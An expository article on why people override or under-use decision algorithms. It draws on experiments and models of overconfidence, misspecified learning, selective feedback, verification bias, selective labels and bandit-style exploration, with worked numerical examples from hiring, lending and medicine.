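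They tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and hard. But 911 participants estimated its chance of solving particular problems at about 90% for the easiest and 65% for the hardest. The participants were too optimistic about the easy problems and too pessimistic about the hard ones, where people could use the help.

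The participants also learned from single results as if they were judging a person. They took each problem's difficulty into account, although it should have made no difference for this algorithm. A failure on an easy problem was estimated to lower their expectations about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one, and a success on a hard problem to raise them about 13 points more than a success on an easy one.

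A field experiment with a chatbot for parents suggests that people are more likely to use an algorithm when its mistakes are understandable. Dreyfuss and Raux paired real answers in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. The two answers in each pair were equally useless, but one was a more understandable mistake. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over links to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the strange ones. The chatbot gave useful answers most of the time, so its strange mistakes were a poor guide to its quality.

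Neither experiment shows that the error would persist over a long record. To see whether it could, Dreyfuss and Raux use Berk-Nash equilibrium, a concept from Esponda and Pouzo (2016). It describes the choices and beliefs that a person with a wrong model of the world can settle into. In equilibrium, she makes the best choice given her belief, and her belief fits the outcomes she sees at least as well as any other her model allows. That belief may still fit poorly, because her model may rule out better ones.

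Suppose a manager has equal numbers of easy and hard problems to assign. People solve 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, the rates in one of the paper's experiments, while a hypothetical algorithm solves 60% and 35%. The manager should give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the algorithm. But if she projects fully, she thinks that whoever is better at one kind must be better at the other, so she considers only which of the two is more able overall.

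A person might estimate ability with the logistic curve that test designers commonly use to relate ability to success. The best-fitting ability is the one whose predicted number of successes matches the actual total. Out of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, people solve 101 in total and the algorithm solves 95. She concludes that the algorithm is slightly less able than people, and that it solves about 75% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. So she assigns every problem to people, overriding the algorithm even on the hard problems, where its success rate is 12 percentage points higher. Seeing more outcomes doesn't help, because they only make her more certain of the total.

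Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this. A manager who projects fully never settles on using the algorithm for just one kind of task, even if that is the best policy. She can also rely on the algorithm too much. If it solves 66% of both kinds, its total is 132, and she gives it the easy problems too, although people are better at them.

They tested this second case with 117 participants, who assigned 60 practice problems to either a person or the algorithm and then made a final choice for each kind of problem. When the algorithm had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, 34% of participants chose it for everything, compared with 15% when it was presented as a black box. The share making the best choice was 55% with the human-like version and 73% with the black box. An earlier sample of 309 people also overused the algorithm less when it was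 a black box, but they were no more likely to make the best choice, apparently because many misjudged which problems people found hard.

The experiment only partly tests whether people misread a visible record, because participants saw results only for the solver they picked. It also suggests that full projection is rare, since more than half of the participants in both groups found the mixed policy that, according to the theorem, a full projector would never settle on. Partial projection can still do harm if the algorithm is only slightly better or makes mistakes that any medical student would catch.

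### Overrating one's own judgment

A decision maker could understand the algorithm perfectly and still override it too often because she overestimates her own judgment. Such overconfidence is hard to tell apart from distrust of the algorithm because both lead to the same decisions.

Suppose a fact-checker is right 70% of the time on her own, and true and false statements are equally common. She thinks a statement is false, but the algorithm gives it an 80% chance of being true. If her errors are independent of the algorithm's, the correct probability that the statement is true is 63%, so she should change her mind. If she believes she is right 85% of the time, her estimate is 41% and she sticks to "false". She also sticks to "false" if she judges her own accuracy correctly but treats the algorithm's 80% as only 65%, which gives 44%.

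Watching a fact-checker work without the algorithm helps distinguish overconfidence from distrust, because only the overconfident one is too sure of herself when she works alone. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky made this kind of comparison in an online fact-checking experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised 2026). Participants judged whether statements were true, with and without seeing a probability from an algorithm based on GPT-4o. When the algorithm was confident, people who saw its estimate would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it.

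The researchers compared judgments made with and without the algorithm's estimate to work out how strongly people responded to it and to their own information. People gave the algorithm about the right weight and gave their own information too much. The researchers conclude that overconfidence explains almost all of the failure to respond enough to the algorithm. This assumes that all participants combine the two sources in the same way, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The researchers also estimate that at least 7.7% of the mistakes people made with the algorithm's help came from errors in updating their beliefs. Most of the mistakes could still have had other causes, such as statements that were hard to check.

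An earlier experiment with professional radiologists points to distrust instead. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) gave radiologists an algorithm's predictions, such as the probability that a patient had pneumonia, and found that this did not improve their performance on average. According to Kovach and colleagues, the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information and ignored that the two were related. A radiologist and an algorithm that look at the same blurred X-ray may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than if they had independent information.

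It is unclear why the two experiments had different results. The fact-checkers were ordinary internet users and the radiologists were experts, and the tasks and algorithms also differed. The experiment with faces doesn't settle the matter. When Kovach and colleagues fitted a similar model to their data, people seemed to give too little weight to both their own first impression and the algorithm, especially the algorithm. However, that model described the average pattern of updating much less well than two alternatives, so its weights may be unreliable.

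Whatever the main cause of underreaction, self-confidence also affects how people use algorithms. Participants who were surer of their first impressions of the faces gave the recommendation less weight. Among people who believed the simulated assistant was equally accurate, Biswas and colleagues found that 10 extra points of self-confidence lowered the odds of letting it answer by about 14%. Relying less on an algorithm for this reason is sensible when the confidence is accurate, but it leads to worse decisions when people are overconfident.

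Overconfidence can't be the whole explanation, because many people in the 2015 experiments chose their own forecasts even though they expected the algorithm's to be better.

### Certain of the wrong thing

In the fact-checking example, the person who overrates herself would presumably find out if she saw enough of her own mistakes. But no amount of evidence can fully correct a misspecified belief, which is one that assigns zero probability to the truth.

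A hypothetical decision maker is right 70% of the time but is certain that she is right 85% of the time. She has an open mind about the algorithm, sees every outcome, and correctly learns that it is right 80% of the time. She concludes that she is more accurate by 5 percentage points, so she overrides the algorithm whenever they disagree. The table shows what she expects over 1,000 cases and what happens, assuming that her errors and the algorithm's are independent.

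| Out of 1,000 cases | What she expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| She is right | 850 | 700 |
| The algorithm is right | 800 | 800 |
| They disagree | 290 | 380 |
| She is right when they disagree | 170 (59%) | 140 (37%) |

By overriding, she gets 100 more cases wrong than if she had followed the algorithm every time. The record is enough to show this, because she disagrees with the algorithm more often than she expected to and is usually wrong when she does. But she gave zero prior probability to being right only 70% of the time, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. She has to attribute her extra mistakes to bad luck or an unusually difficult run of patients. This is also an equilibrium in Esponda and Pouzo's sense. Overriding is the best choice given her beliefs, and 80% is the best-fitting estimate of the algorithm's accuracy, so nothing she sees gives her a reason to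 change.

Here at least she gets the algorithm right. If she sees only the combined results of her work with it, her overconfidence can also spoil what she learns about the algorithm. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, studied a person who is certain of an inflated view of her own ability and uses her results to learn about something else that affects them. A simple version of the problem is

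results = ability + quality of the algorithm − (reliance − quality of the algorithm)²

so she does best when her reliance on the algorithm matches its quality. Suppose that she starts with exactly the right reliance but overrates her ability by 0.16. Her results are 0.16 lower than she expected. She is certain that her ability is not the problem, so she blames the algorithm, and the quality that would explain the shortfall is 0.14 below the true one.

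She then relies on the algorithm less, which makes her results worse, and she blames the algorithm for that too. If she continues, she ends up underrating it by 0.20, which is more than she overrated herself at the start. Her results are 0.04 lower than if she had never changed how much she relied on it. Learning makes her worse off because each adjustment produces new evidence that seems to confirm the last one.

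The example depends heavily on the decision maker being certain of her own accuracy, and hardly anyone is. Suppose the decision maker in the table allows a 1% chance that she is right 70% of the time rather than 85%. Each of her mistakes is twice as likely if the lower figure is true. Following the algorithm becomes the better choice once she gives the lower figure a probability above one third, and by learning from her own results she would reach that point after about 54 cases on average. Even if she gave each result only half its proper weight, she would need only about 110. A professional who has made thousands of decisions with full feedback and still overrates herself this much can't be using the feedback properly.

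An experiment in *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) suggests that people who are confident in a wrong answer may stop paying attention to feedback. Participants spent 200 rounds judging how likely something was given the result of an imperfect test, and got feedback along the way. Many people neglect the base rate in such problems. For instance, if the base rate is 15% and the test is right 80% of the time, the probability after a positive result is 41%, but a common answer is 80%.

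Some participants knew the base rate and the reliability of the test from the start, while others had to learn from feedback alone. The first group ended up further from the correct answer. The researchers argue that these participants used the numbers to work out an answer that seemed right, so they were confident in it and took less notice of what happened afterwards. People without the numbers had no such answer and had to look at the outcomes.

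An experienced doctor is more like the people who had the numbers. She has training and a method, and can usually explain why she overrode the algorithm. If she is sure enough of her own accuracy, she may see little point in reading the follow-up reports, even though the hospital sends her every one.

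## Which outcomes an override leaves unobserved

Few hospitals could send the doctor a report on every patient. In many jobs nobody could compile such a record, because some outcomes can be observed only if the decision maker chooses a particular option. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) separate tasks where the decision can affect the outcome from tasks where it can't. They note that laboratory experiments often use the second kind, and most of the experiments described so far do too. For example, a participant's guess about how many airline passengers a state has doesn't change the number.

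### Forecasts, opportunities and repairs

A weather forecaster who overrides a model's prediction of rain still learns by evening whether it rained, so she can check the prediction if somebody stored it. Even a lost prediction may be recoverable. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that one can rerun an algorithm on old cases to see what it would have recommended, but cannot do this with a person. Once a loan officer has decided with the algorithm's advice in front of her, it is too late to find out what she would have decided without it. An organisation that wants to compare her with the algorithm should therefore record her judgment before she sees its recommendation.

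A manager who overrides a demand forecast can usually still check it against sales, unless the product sells out. If the algorithm recommends ordering 80 coats, but she orders 50 and the shop sells them all, she knows only that demand was at least 50 and can't tell whether 80 was right.

In decisions about hiring, lending, bail and biopsies, people normally observe the outcome after only one of the two choices. An employer learns how well an applicant works by hiring him, a lender learns whether a borrower repays by lending to him, and a court learns whether a defendant comes back for trial by releasing him. This is called selective feedback. Sometimes the other choice also produces a little evidence. For example, a cancer that the doctor missed may cause symptoms a year later, although the patient may by then be seeing another doctor.

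A repair changes the outcome the algorithm predicted. Suppose an algorithm flags 100 pumps, 60 of which would break down if left alone, and a repair prevents nine breakdowns in ten. If the engineer repairs all 100, only 6 break down. Anyone who scores the algorithm by counting breakdowns will think it was right about 6 pumps when it was right about 60. Guerdan and colleagues describe the same problem in social services, where the purpose of predicting a bad outcome is to prevent it. They cite work by Coston and others, which found that models that ignore the effect of past help underestimate the risk to the high-risk people who would benefit most from help.

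An engineer who overrides the algorithm and leaves a flagged pump alone will find out whether the warning was correct, though the pump may break. If she repairs the pump, she won't see whether it would have failed. Hiring is the reverse, because an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them.

Many real decisions both reveal an outcome and affect it. A company that hires someone also trains him, so its decision partly determines how well he does. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) excludes this effect from its hiring example by assuming that an applicant has the same ability whether or not the company hires him. The next example makes the same assumption.

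### A thousand applicants

A manager and an algorithm each assess 1,000 applicants, and each would hire 400 of them. The manager has the final say.

| | She hires | She rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommends hiring | 250, outcomes seen | 150, outcomes unseen |
| Algorithm recommends rejecting | 150, outcomes seen | 450, outcomes unseen |

A hiring manager overrides the algorithm 300 times, hiring 150 people it would reject and rejecting 150 it would hire. Of the 150 she hires against its advice, 90 (60%) succeed. Whether her overrides helped depends on how many of the 150 she rejected would have succeeded.

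| Success rate of the rejected 150, had she hired them | Good hires she missed | Net effect of her overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90 more good hires |
| 40% | 60 | 30 more |
| 60% | 90 | None |
| 70% | 105 | 15 fewer |
| 100% | 150 | 60 fewer |

Her data are the same in every row. Another ten years of hiring would give her a more precise estimate of the 60% and tell her nothing about the people she turned away. (Even the 60% is doubtful if "success" means a good performance review and she writes the reviews.)

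The 450 applicants whom both would reject make no difference to the comparison, so only 150 of the 600 unseen outcomes matter. D'Amour gives a general formula for how much uncertainty they cause if one assumes nothing about them:

width of the range = (1 + *c*) × share of cases that she rejects and the algorithm accepts

The range covers the possible differences in performance between the algorithm and the manager, and *c* is how bad a wrong rejection is relative to a wrong acceptance. If the two mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the range is 2 × 15% wide, or 300 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The algorithm could make anywhere from 180 more mistakes than the manager to 120 fewer.

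D'Amour encountered this problem as a graduate student, while advising a company that made very small loans. D'Amour could check whether borrowers repaid the loans that officers had approved and the algorithm would have refused. But when an officer refused a loan that the algorithm would have approved, no loan was made, so there was no outcome to check. The company could therefore test whether the algorithm was right to be stricter than its staff, but not whether it was right to be more lenient.

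A default costs the lender money, while refusing an applicant who would have repaid mainly hurts that applicant. The lender therefore has less reason to look for wrongful refusals, which are also the mistakes it can't see.

### How a poor judge can have a good record

In 1978, long before the recent experiments on algorithms, Einhorn and Hogarth published a formal model in *Psychological Review* of how people can remain confident in judgments with little or no validity. They summarised it three years later in *Behavioral Decision Theory* (1981). Unobserved outcomes are part of the explanation. An employer can't normally assess the applicants she rejects, and the outcomes she does see can be good for reasons that have little to do with her judgment.

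One reason is the base rate. If 60% of all applicants would succeed, a manager who hired by tossing a coin would see 60% of her hires succeed. The 60% in the example could therefore reflect no skill.

Another is the share of applicants she hires. Suppose that 60% of 1,000 applicants would succeed, that the manager's ratings correlate at only 0.3 with later performance, and that she hires the 100 she rates highest. If ratings and performance both follow a bell curve, about 79 of the 100 will succeed. She has good reason to be pleased with them, but about 520 of the 900 people she rejected would have succeeded too.

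The decision may also help cause the outcome she predicted. Einhorn and Hogarth give the example of a waiter who believes he can tell which customers will tip well and gives them better service. If better service leads to bigger tips, his predictions come true even if he has no ability to tell who will tip well. He could test his judgment by serving some of the promising customers badly and some of the unpromising ones well, but this would cost him tips if his judgment is good. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that people who understood this dilemma would necessarily choose to learn. A manager who gives the best projects to the recruits she had high hopes for is in much the same position as the waiter.

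In their model, people could learn and maintain overconfidence in poor judgment under a wide range of conditions, although a model can't show how often those conditions occur. Under selective feedback, even someone who is willing to doubt her own accuracy and takes every result she sees seriously can remain overconfident.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers ran into the same difficulty when they evaluated diagnostic tests. To measure a test's accuracy, they need to know which patients have the disease, and often only an expensive or invasive procedure can establish that. Doctors tend to reserve the procedure for patients who seem to be at high risk. Verification bias is the error that comes from judging the test only by the patients who had the procedure. Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about it in 1978, Begg and Greenes published a way to correct for it in 1983, and de Véricourt and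 Gurkan cite both papers in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*.

In the biopsy example, the better algorithm, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, flags 180 patients (90 with cancer) and clears 820 (10 with cancer). If the doctor biopsies everyone it flags and a random tenth of those it clears, she will find about 91 cancers. The algorithm flagged 90 of these, so its sensitivity appears to be 99% instead of 90%. She will also confirm that about 171 patients are healthy, but the algorithm cleared only about 81 of them, so its specificity appears to be 47% instead of 90%.

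The Begg and Greenes correction uses the disease rate among checked patients to estimate the number of cases among unchecked ones. Here, biopsies of 82 cleared patients found one cancer, which implies about 10 cancers among all 820 cleared patients. Adding these to the 90 cancers among flagged patients gives the correct sensitivity and specificity, both 90%.

This works because the doctor chose whom to biopsy based only on the algorithm's output. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the rates of disease after a positive and a negative result are unbiased in that case, but not if other information about the patient also influenced the choice. A doctor who overrides the algorithm is using other information, so the rates are no longer unbiased.

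Suppose she ignores the algorithm and biopsies only the patients she suspects, with the same 80% sensitivity and specificity as before. If her errors are independent of the algorithm's among patients with the same true condition, she finds cancer in 80% of the flagged patients she biopsies and 4.7% of the cleared patients she biopsies. The correction applies these rates to all flagged and all cleared patients, although she biopsied only the ones she suspected in each group. It therefore estimates that there are about 183 cancers when there are 100, and that the algorithm has a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 96%.

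The uncorrected figures would have been right in this case. The algorithm flagged 72 of the 80 cancers she found and cleared 162 of the 180 healthy patients she biopsied, which is 90% of each group. But this assumes that she and the algorithm make independent errors, which may well be false if the same faint tumours are hard for both to detect. The right method depends on why she checked those patients, and she may not have recorded that in her notes.

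### Selective labels, and how they can flatter an algorithm

In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave its name to the difficulty of evaluating an algorithm when human decisions determine which labels exist. Its main example was bail. A defendant in jail can't skip his court date, so nobody knows whether he would have skipped it if the judge had released him. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the data, such as how he behaved in the courtroom, so two defendants with identical files may differ in a way that explains why she released only one of them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared an algorithm with bail judges and concluded that such comparisons need unbiased estimates of what would have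 happened under the other decision.

The missing outcomes can make either the person or the algorithm look too good. Suppose that 200 of the 250 applicants whom the manager and the algorithm both wanted to hire succeed. The company that sells the algorithm could truthfully advertise that 80% of the recommended applicants who got the job did well, compared with 60% of those she hired against its advice. But the 80% comes only from people who had also passed her interview, and neither figure depends on how the 150 recommended applicants she rejected would have done. If only 40% of those 150 would have succeeded, hiring everyone the algorithm recommended would have produced 260 good employees out of 400, or 65%, compared with the 290 she got. If 70% would have succeeded, it would have produced 305.

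Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can mislead regulators too. For instance, such figures may overstate an algorithm's accuracy if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but the documentation may leave out the cases that matter most for assessing that accuracy.

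Selective labels can also make the algorithm less accurate. Guerdan and colleagues cite evidence that models predicting rearrest are less accurate for groups that judges had often denied bail, because the models had fewer outcomes from those groups to train on.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest way to fill in the missing outcomes is to assume that rejected applicants would have done as well as hired applicants with the same file. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random." Liu and colleagues show that it allows a single estimate of an algorithm's performance instead of a range. If the 150 recommended applicants whom the manager rejected had files like those of the 250 she hired, the assumption implies that 80% of them would have succeeded and that her overrides led to 30 fewer good hires. But it also implies that she learned nothing useful from interviewing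 them, and whether she did is one of the things the company wants to find out.

A weaker assumption limits how different the two groups can be. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) let the researcher choose the limit and calculate the range of performance it allows. If the rejected applicants were at most 10 percentage points less likely to succeed than the hired ones, and no more likely, their success rate was between 70% and 80%, and the manager's overrides lost the company between 15 and 30 good hires. If the limit is 20 points, the rate could be as low as 60%, where her overrides make no difference, so it is no longer certain that they lost the company good hires. Rambachan and colleagues call such a limit a breakdown level. Someone who knows the company can then consider whether her interviews are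 good enough to pick out applicants whose chances are 20 points worse than their files suggest.

The researchers applied the method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. In an analysis that ignored the missing outcomes, a credit score appeared more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculated how different the unobserved cases would have to be for this gap to disappear. Changing the assumptions about those cases also considerably changed which applicants counted as high risks, so it could affect who gets a loan.

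Sometimes a related outcome is available for everyone. Rambachan and colleagues mention defaults on other loans as a stand-in for the outcome of the loan the bank refused, and a patient's later health as a stand-in for the result of the test the doctor didn't order. For the manager, it could be how rejected applicants did at other companies. A substitute helps only as far as it tracks the outcome she cares about, and someone who fails as a salesman at one company may do well at another.

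A colleague with different standards can also supply some of the missing evidence. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one person might have accepted an applicant whom another rejected. Suppose the company assigns applicants at random to the manager and a more lenient colleague. The colleague hires 360 of the 400 applicants whom the algorithm recommends, and 270 of them succeed. If the 40 rejected applicants would all have succeeded too, the total would be 310. Apart from chance differences, then, between 270 and 310 of the manager's own 400 recommended applicants would succeed if hired. She hired 250 of them, and 200 succeeded. Between 70 and 110 of the 150 she rejected would therefore have succeeded, a rate of 47% to 73%.

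Without the colleague, the possible rates ran from 0% to 100%, so the range is now much narrower. It still doesn't settle whether the manager should have followed the algorithm, because her overrides could have gained or lost up to 20 good hires. D'Amour describes a result by Ben-Michael and others that sometimes narrows the range further. It combines the successes from the decision maker who revealed more successes with the failures from the one who revealed more failures. That makes no difference here, because the colleague revealed more of both. Hiring some of the 40 applicants whom even the colleague turned down would help.

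## When overriding means never trying the algorithm

The hiring manager could at least compare her own choices with the algorithm's recommendations. A doctor who never opens the software can't do that unless someone runs it on the same patients later. She overrides it without finding out where she disagrees with it. Everything she knows about its accuracy comes from the occasions when she chose to rely on it.

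### Two arms and a greedy rule

Statisticians call this kind of choice a two-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler has two machines with unknown payout rates and learns about each one only by playing it. Here the two machines are the doctor's own judgment and the algorithm, and a correct decision is a win.

Someone who follows the greedy rule always picks the arm that currently looks better. The alternative is exploration, which means sometimes picking the other arm to learn more about it. One way to explore is to add an exploration bonus to the estimate for each arm. The less she has seen of an arm, the larger its bonus.

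Suppose the doctor knows that she is right 70% of the time. The algorithm is right 80% of the time, but she doesn't know that. Her starting belief about it is what statisticians write as Beta(3,1), which treats the algorithm as if she had already seen it make three correct calls and one error. Her estimate of its accuracy at any time is

estimate = (3 + correct calls) / (4 + times used)

Her estimate starts at 75% and she follows the greedy rule, so she uses the algorithm as long as her estimate is at least 70%. She finds out whether the algorithm was right only when she uses it, so she learns nothing about it when she decides alone.

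If the algorithm errs on its first try, her estimate drops to 3/5, or 60%, and she stops using it. If it is right once and then errs, her estimate is 4/6, or 67%, and she also stops. An algorithm that is 80% accurate will start in one of these two ways 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2). After she stops, she gets no new evidence, so her estimate never changes and she never goes back.

Even if she is still using the algorithm after two tries, she may give up on it later. A score can track this by adding 3 points for each correct call and subtracting 7 for each error, so that an algorithm that is right 70% of the time breaks even on average. Her starting belief counts as three correct calls and one error, so the score starts at 2, and she uses the algorithm until the score falls below zero. At the algorithm's true accuracy, the score rises by an average of 1 point per use, but about 55% of doctors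 who start with this belief still eventually give up on the algorithm for good.

Now let her see the algorithm's hits and misses on every patient, including those she decides on alone. Nothing else changes.

| Patients so far | Would use the algorithm next, if she sees its results only when she uses it | Would use it next, if she always sees its results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 5 | 57% | 74% |
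| 10 | 52% | 88% |
| 20 | 48% | 91% |
| 100 | 45% | 99% |

In both columns, early errors lead the same 36% of doctors to stop using the algorithm. But a doctor who can keep watching it sees it recover, and its score rises back above zero. She doesn't get stuck avoiding the algorithm, even though she is just as greedy and starts with the same belief.

The doctors who quit all update by Bayes' rule, and each makes the best choice for the next patient given what she has seen, so it would be a stretch to call them biased. Their mistake is to ignore the patients after that. A doctor who quits after an error on the first try should still think there is a 35% chance that the algorithm is better than she is. If she has 1,000 patients ahead of her, finding out for certain would let her make about 39 more correct decisions on average. Given her estimate that the algorithm is right 60% of the time,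 she should expect to make about 5 fewer correct decisions over 50 more tries, but she would usually learn most of what she needs to know. If she had only a handful of patients left, quitting would be reasonable.

### An experiment with moving dots

In *Explaining Algorithm Aversion with Metacognitive Bandits*, Kumar, Patel and colleagues (2021) tested whether a bandit model behaves like real people. Forty people from a University of Illinois subject pool took part for course credit. In each of 240 trials, participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second and judged whether it was mostly drifting left or right. They rated their confidence in this first answer as low, medium or high, and then chose whether to ask a simulated algorithm for advice.

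Participants who asked for the algorithm's recommendation could change their answer after seeing it, and then learned whether their final answer was right. Those who didn't ask learned only whether their own answer was right, so they couldn't learn how accurate the algorithm was.

The algorithm was right 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the participants' first answers. Yet participants consulted it less often as the experiment went on. Some stopped after a few trials, while others kept consulting it to the end.

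In the model, a simulated user counts how many answers she and the algorithm have each gotten right and wrong. From these counts, she works out a range of plausible accuracies for each and takes the 90th percentile. This gives an exploration bonus to the source she knows less about. She then subtracts 0.1 from the algorithm's value for the time and effort of asking, and chooses the source with the higher value.

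All the simulated users started with the same beliefs and followed the same rule, but their behaviour varied as widely as the real participants' did, only because they saw different runs of hits and misses. One of them consulted the algorithm on the first trial, saw it make a mistake, and never consulted it again.

That user had an exploration bonus and still quit after one error because she started with almost no opinion of the algorithm. Kumar and colleagues gave their users a prior worth about a fifth of a single observation, so one error cut the estimate from 50% to about 8%. Even the top of the plausible range fell to roughly 31%, far below what the user thought she could manage herself. The same kind of bonus works much better with the Beta(3,1) belief. After an error on the first try, the 90th percentile is still 86%, so the doctor tries again. She would quit early only if the algorithm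 got its first three patients wrong, which happens less than 1% of the time, and only about 4% of doctors would ever give up on it. A bonus protects a new algorithm best if the person has some reason to expect it to be good.

In the model, a person can also abandon the algorithm without seeing any early errors. If the algorithm is only slightly more accurate, consulting it can be more trouble than the added accuracy is worth. Someone who stops for that reason may be making a sensible decision.

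Kumar and colleagues compared the model with the data only on general patterns, and did not fit it to individual participants. The experiment can't show that early bad luck made people stop. Boredom would also make people ask less often over 240 trials, particularly when they were earning course credit rather than money for correct answers. The study does establish that people can behave this way without disliking algorithms.

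### Incomplete learning and the hot stove

Economists studied this trap long before anyone applied it to algorithms. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) considers a seller who doesn't know how customers respond to different prices. *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) describes Rothschild's result that a seller who chooses among a finite set of prices is not certain to learn the truth about demand, even if she follows the optimal policy. This is a stronger claim than the one about the greedy doctor, because a seller who gives future profit its proper weight experiments more. But she still discounts the future, so after enough bad luck, learning more is no longer worth the profit she would give up.

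Harrison and colleagues look at a greedy seller who knows that one of two demand models is correct. The chance of a sale at price *p* is 1.4 − 0.9*p* under the first model and 0.8 − 0.3*p* under the second. The best price is about 0.78 if the first is true and 1.33 if the second is true. At a price of 1, both models give a 50% chance of a sale, so she can't learn which is right from whether a customer buys. If she gives the second model a probability of two thirds, 1 is also the price with the highest expected profit, so she charges it forever. She loses about 8% of the profit she could have made if the first model is true, and about 6% if the second is, even though she sees the result of every offer.

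For the doctor, deciding alone is like the seller's charging a price of 1. It produces plenty of results, but none that show whether the algorithm is more accurate than she is. The seller can solve her problem while losing little revenue. Harrison and colleagues prove that if she keeps her prices some distance from the uninformative one, her beliefs approach the truth exponentially fast. They also describe two modified versions of the greedy rule whose total expected loss stays below a fixed limit, however many customers arrive.

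Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, gave the trap its best-known name, the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They offer it as an alternative to the usual explanations, character and culture, for why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change. Someone who repeats what has worked and drops what hasn't will also look cautious.

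A learner who seeks out options she thinks well of will correct her overestimates but not her underestimates, as Denrell explains in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. In the doctor's example, if the algorithm were right only 60% of the time, her optimistic starting belief would lead her to try it, and she would abandon it for good after fewer than ten tries on average. If she had started with the slightly less favourable belief Beta(2,1), which puts its accuracy at 67%, she would never have tried it, however accurate it was. Denrell extends the argument to people who merely use an option less often when they think it is worse. They can still correct an underestimate, but it lasts longer than an overestimate because they gather less evidence about the option.

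The hot stove effect can't explain the results of the 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, because participants saw every practice result. But it may explain some of what looks like algorithm aversion in the workplace, where a person can see an error, stop using the algorithm and never see another of its results.

### Tasting apples

Computer scientists study selective feedback too. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, named the problem after someone sorting apples who can find out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. She makes a mistake if she tastes a bad apple or throws away a good one, but she never finds out that an apple she threw away was good.

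Suppose there are many varieties of apple and only one is good, but the sorter doesn't know which. If she were told the quality of every apple, including those she throws away, she could throw them all away until she heard that one was good. She would then know the good variety after a single mistake. Without that feedback, she learns nothing from the apples she throws away, so she has to taste some that she expects to be bad.

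If she tastes a random 1% of 10,000 apples, she will taste at most about 100 bad ones and throw away about 100 good ones before she finds the right variety. Tasting more often wastes more tastes, and tasting less often delays the discovery. Helmbold and colleagues later proved a general guarantee of this kind, which Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) restate in *Apple Tasting*. Take a method that, with full feedback, wrongly accepts at most *M*<sub>+</sub> cases and wrongly rejects at most *M*<sub>−</sub>. It can be converted into a method for one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over *T* cases is at most

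*M*<sub>+</sub> + 2√(*T* × *M*<sub>−</sub>)

In the apple example, *M*<sub>+</sub> is 0 and *M*<sub>−</sub> is 1, so the limit is 2 × √10,000, or 200 mistakes. For a million apples it is 2,000. The number of mistakes keeps growing, but as a share of all apples it falls from 2% to 0.2%.

If instead only one variety is bad, the sorter makes only one mistake even with one-sided feedback, because she tastes everything until she bites into the bad variety. So how many mistakes the missing feedback causes depends on whether she accepts or rejects by default. Similarly, if the hospital's routine is to use the algorithm unless the doctor has a reason not to, she will find out about a bad algorithm in the ordinary course of work, but if the routine is to decide alone, she has to make a special effort to find out about a good one.

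Raman and colleagues show that these examples are typical. When one of the rules being considered is perfectly accurate, the expected number of mistakes under one-sided feedback either stays below a fixed limit, grows with the square root of the number of cases, or grows in proportion to it. Square-root growth doesn't occur with full feedback. When no rule is perfect, as in medicine, they count how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best available rule. That number still grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases, as long as the set of rules is not too complex.

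These guarantees hold even if an adversary picks the cases to cause as many mistakes as possible, so the learner should usually make fewer mistakes with ordinary patients. The learner also doesn't need to make random choices. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, Chase and Mehalel (2025) found that for a learner who takes advice from experts and never chooses at random, the best achievable number of mistakes still grows with the square root of the number of cases when the number of experts and the quality of their advice stay fixed.

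### How much exploration is enough

The simplest remedy for the greedy doctor is to postpone judgment. If she uses the algorithm on her first 20 patients, whatever the results, and only then returns to the greedy rule, the chance that she eventually abandons the algorithm falls from 55% to about 20%. With 100 patients, it falls to about 1%. A trial of two or three patients is close to useless, because chance affects the results more than the algorithm's accuracy does.

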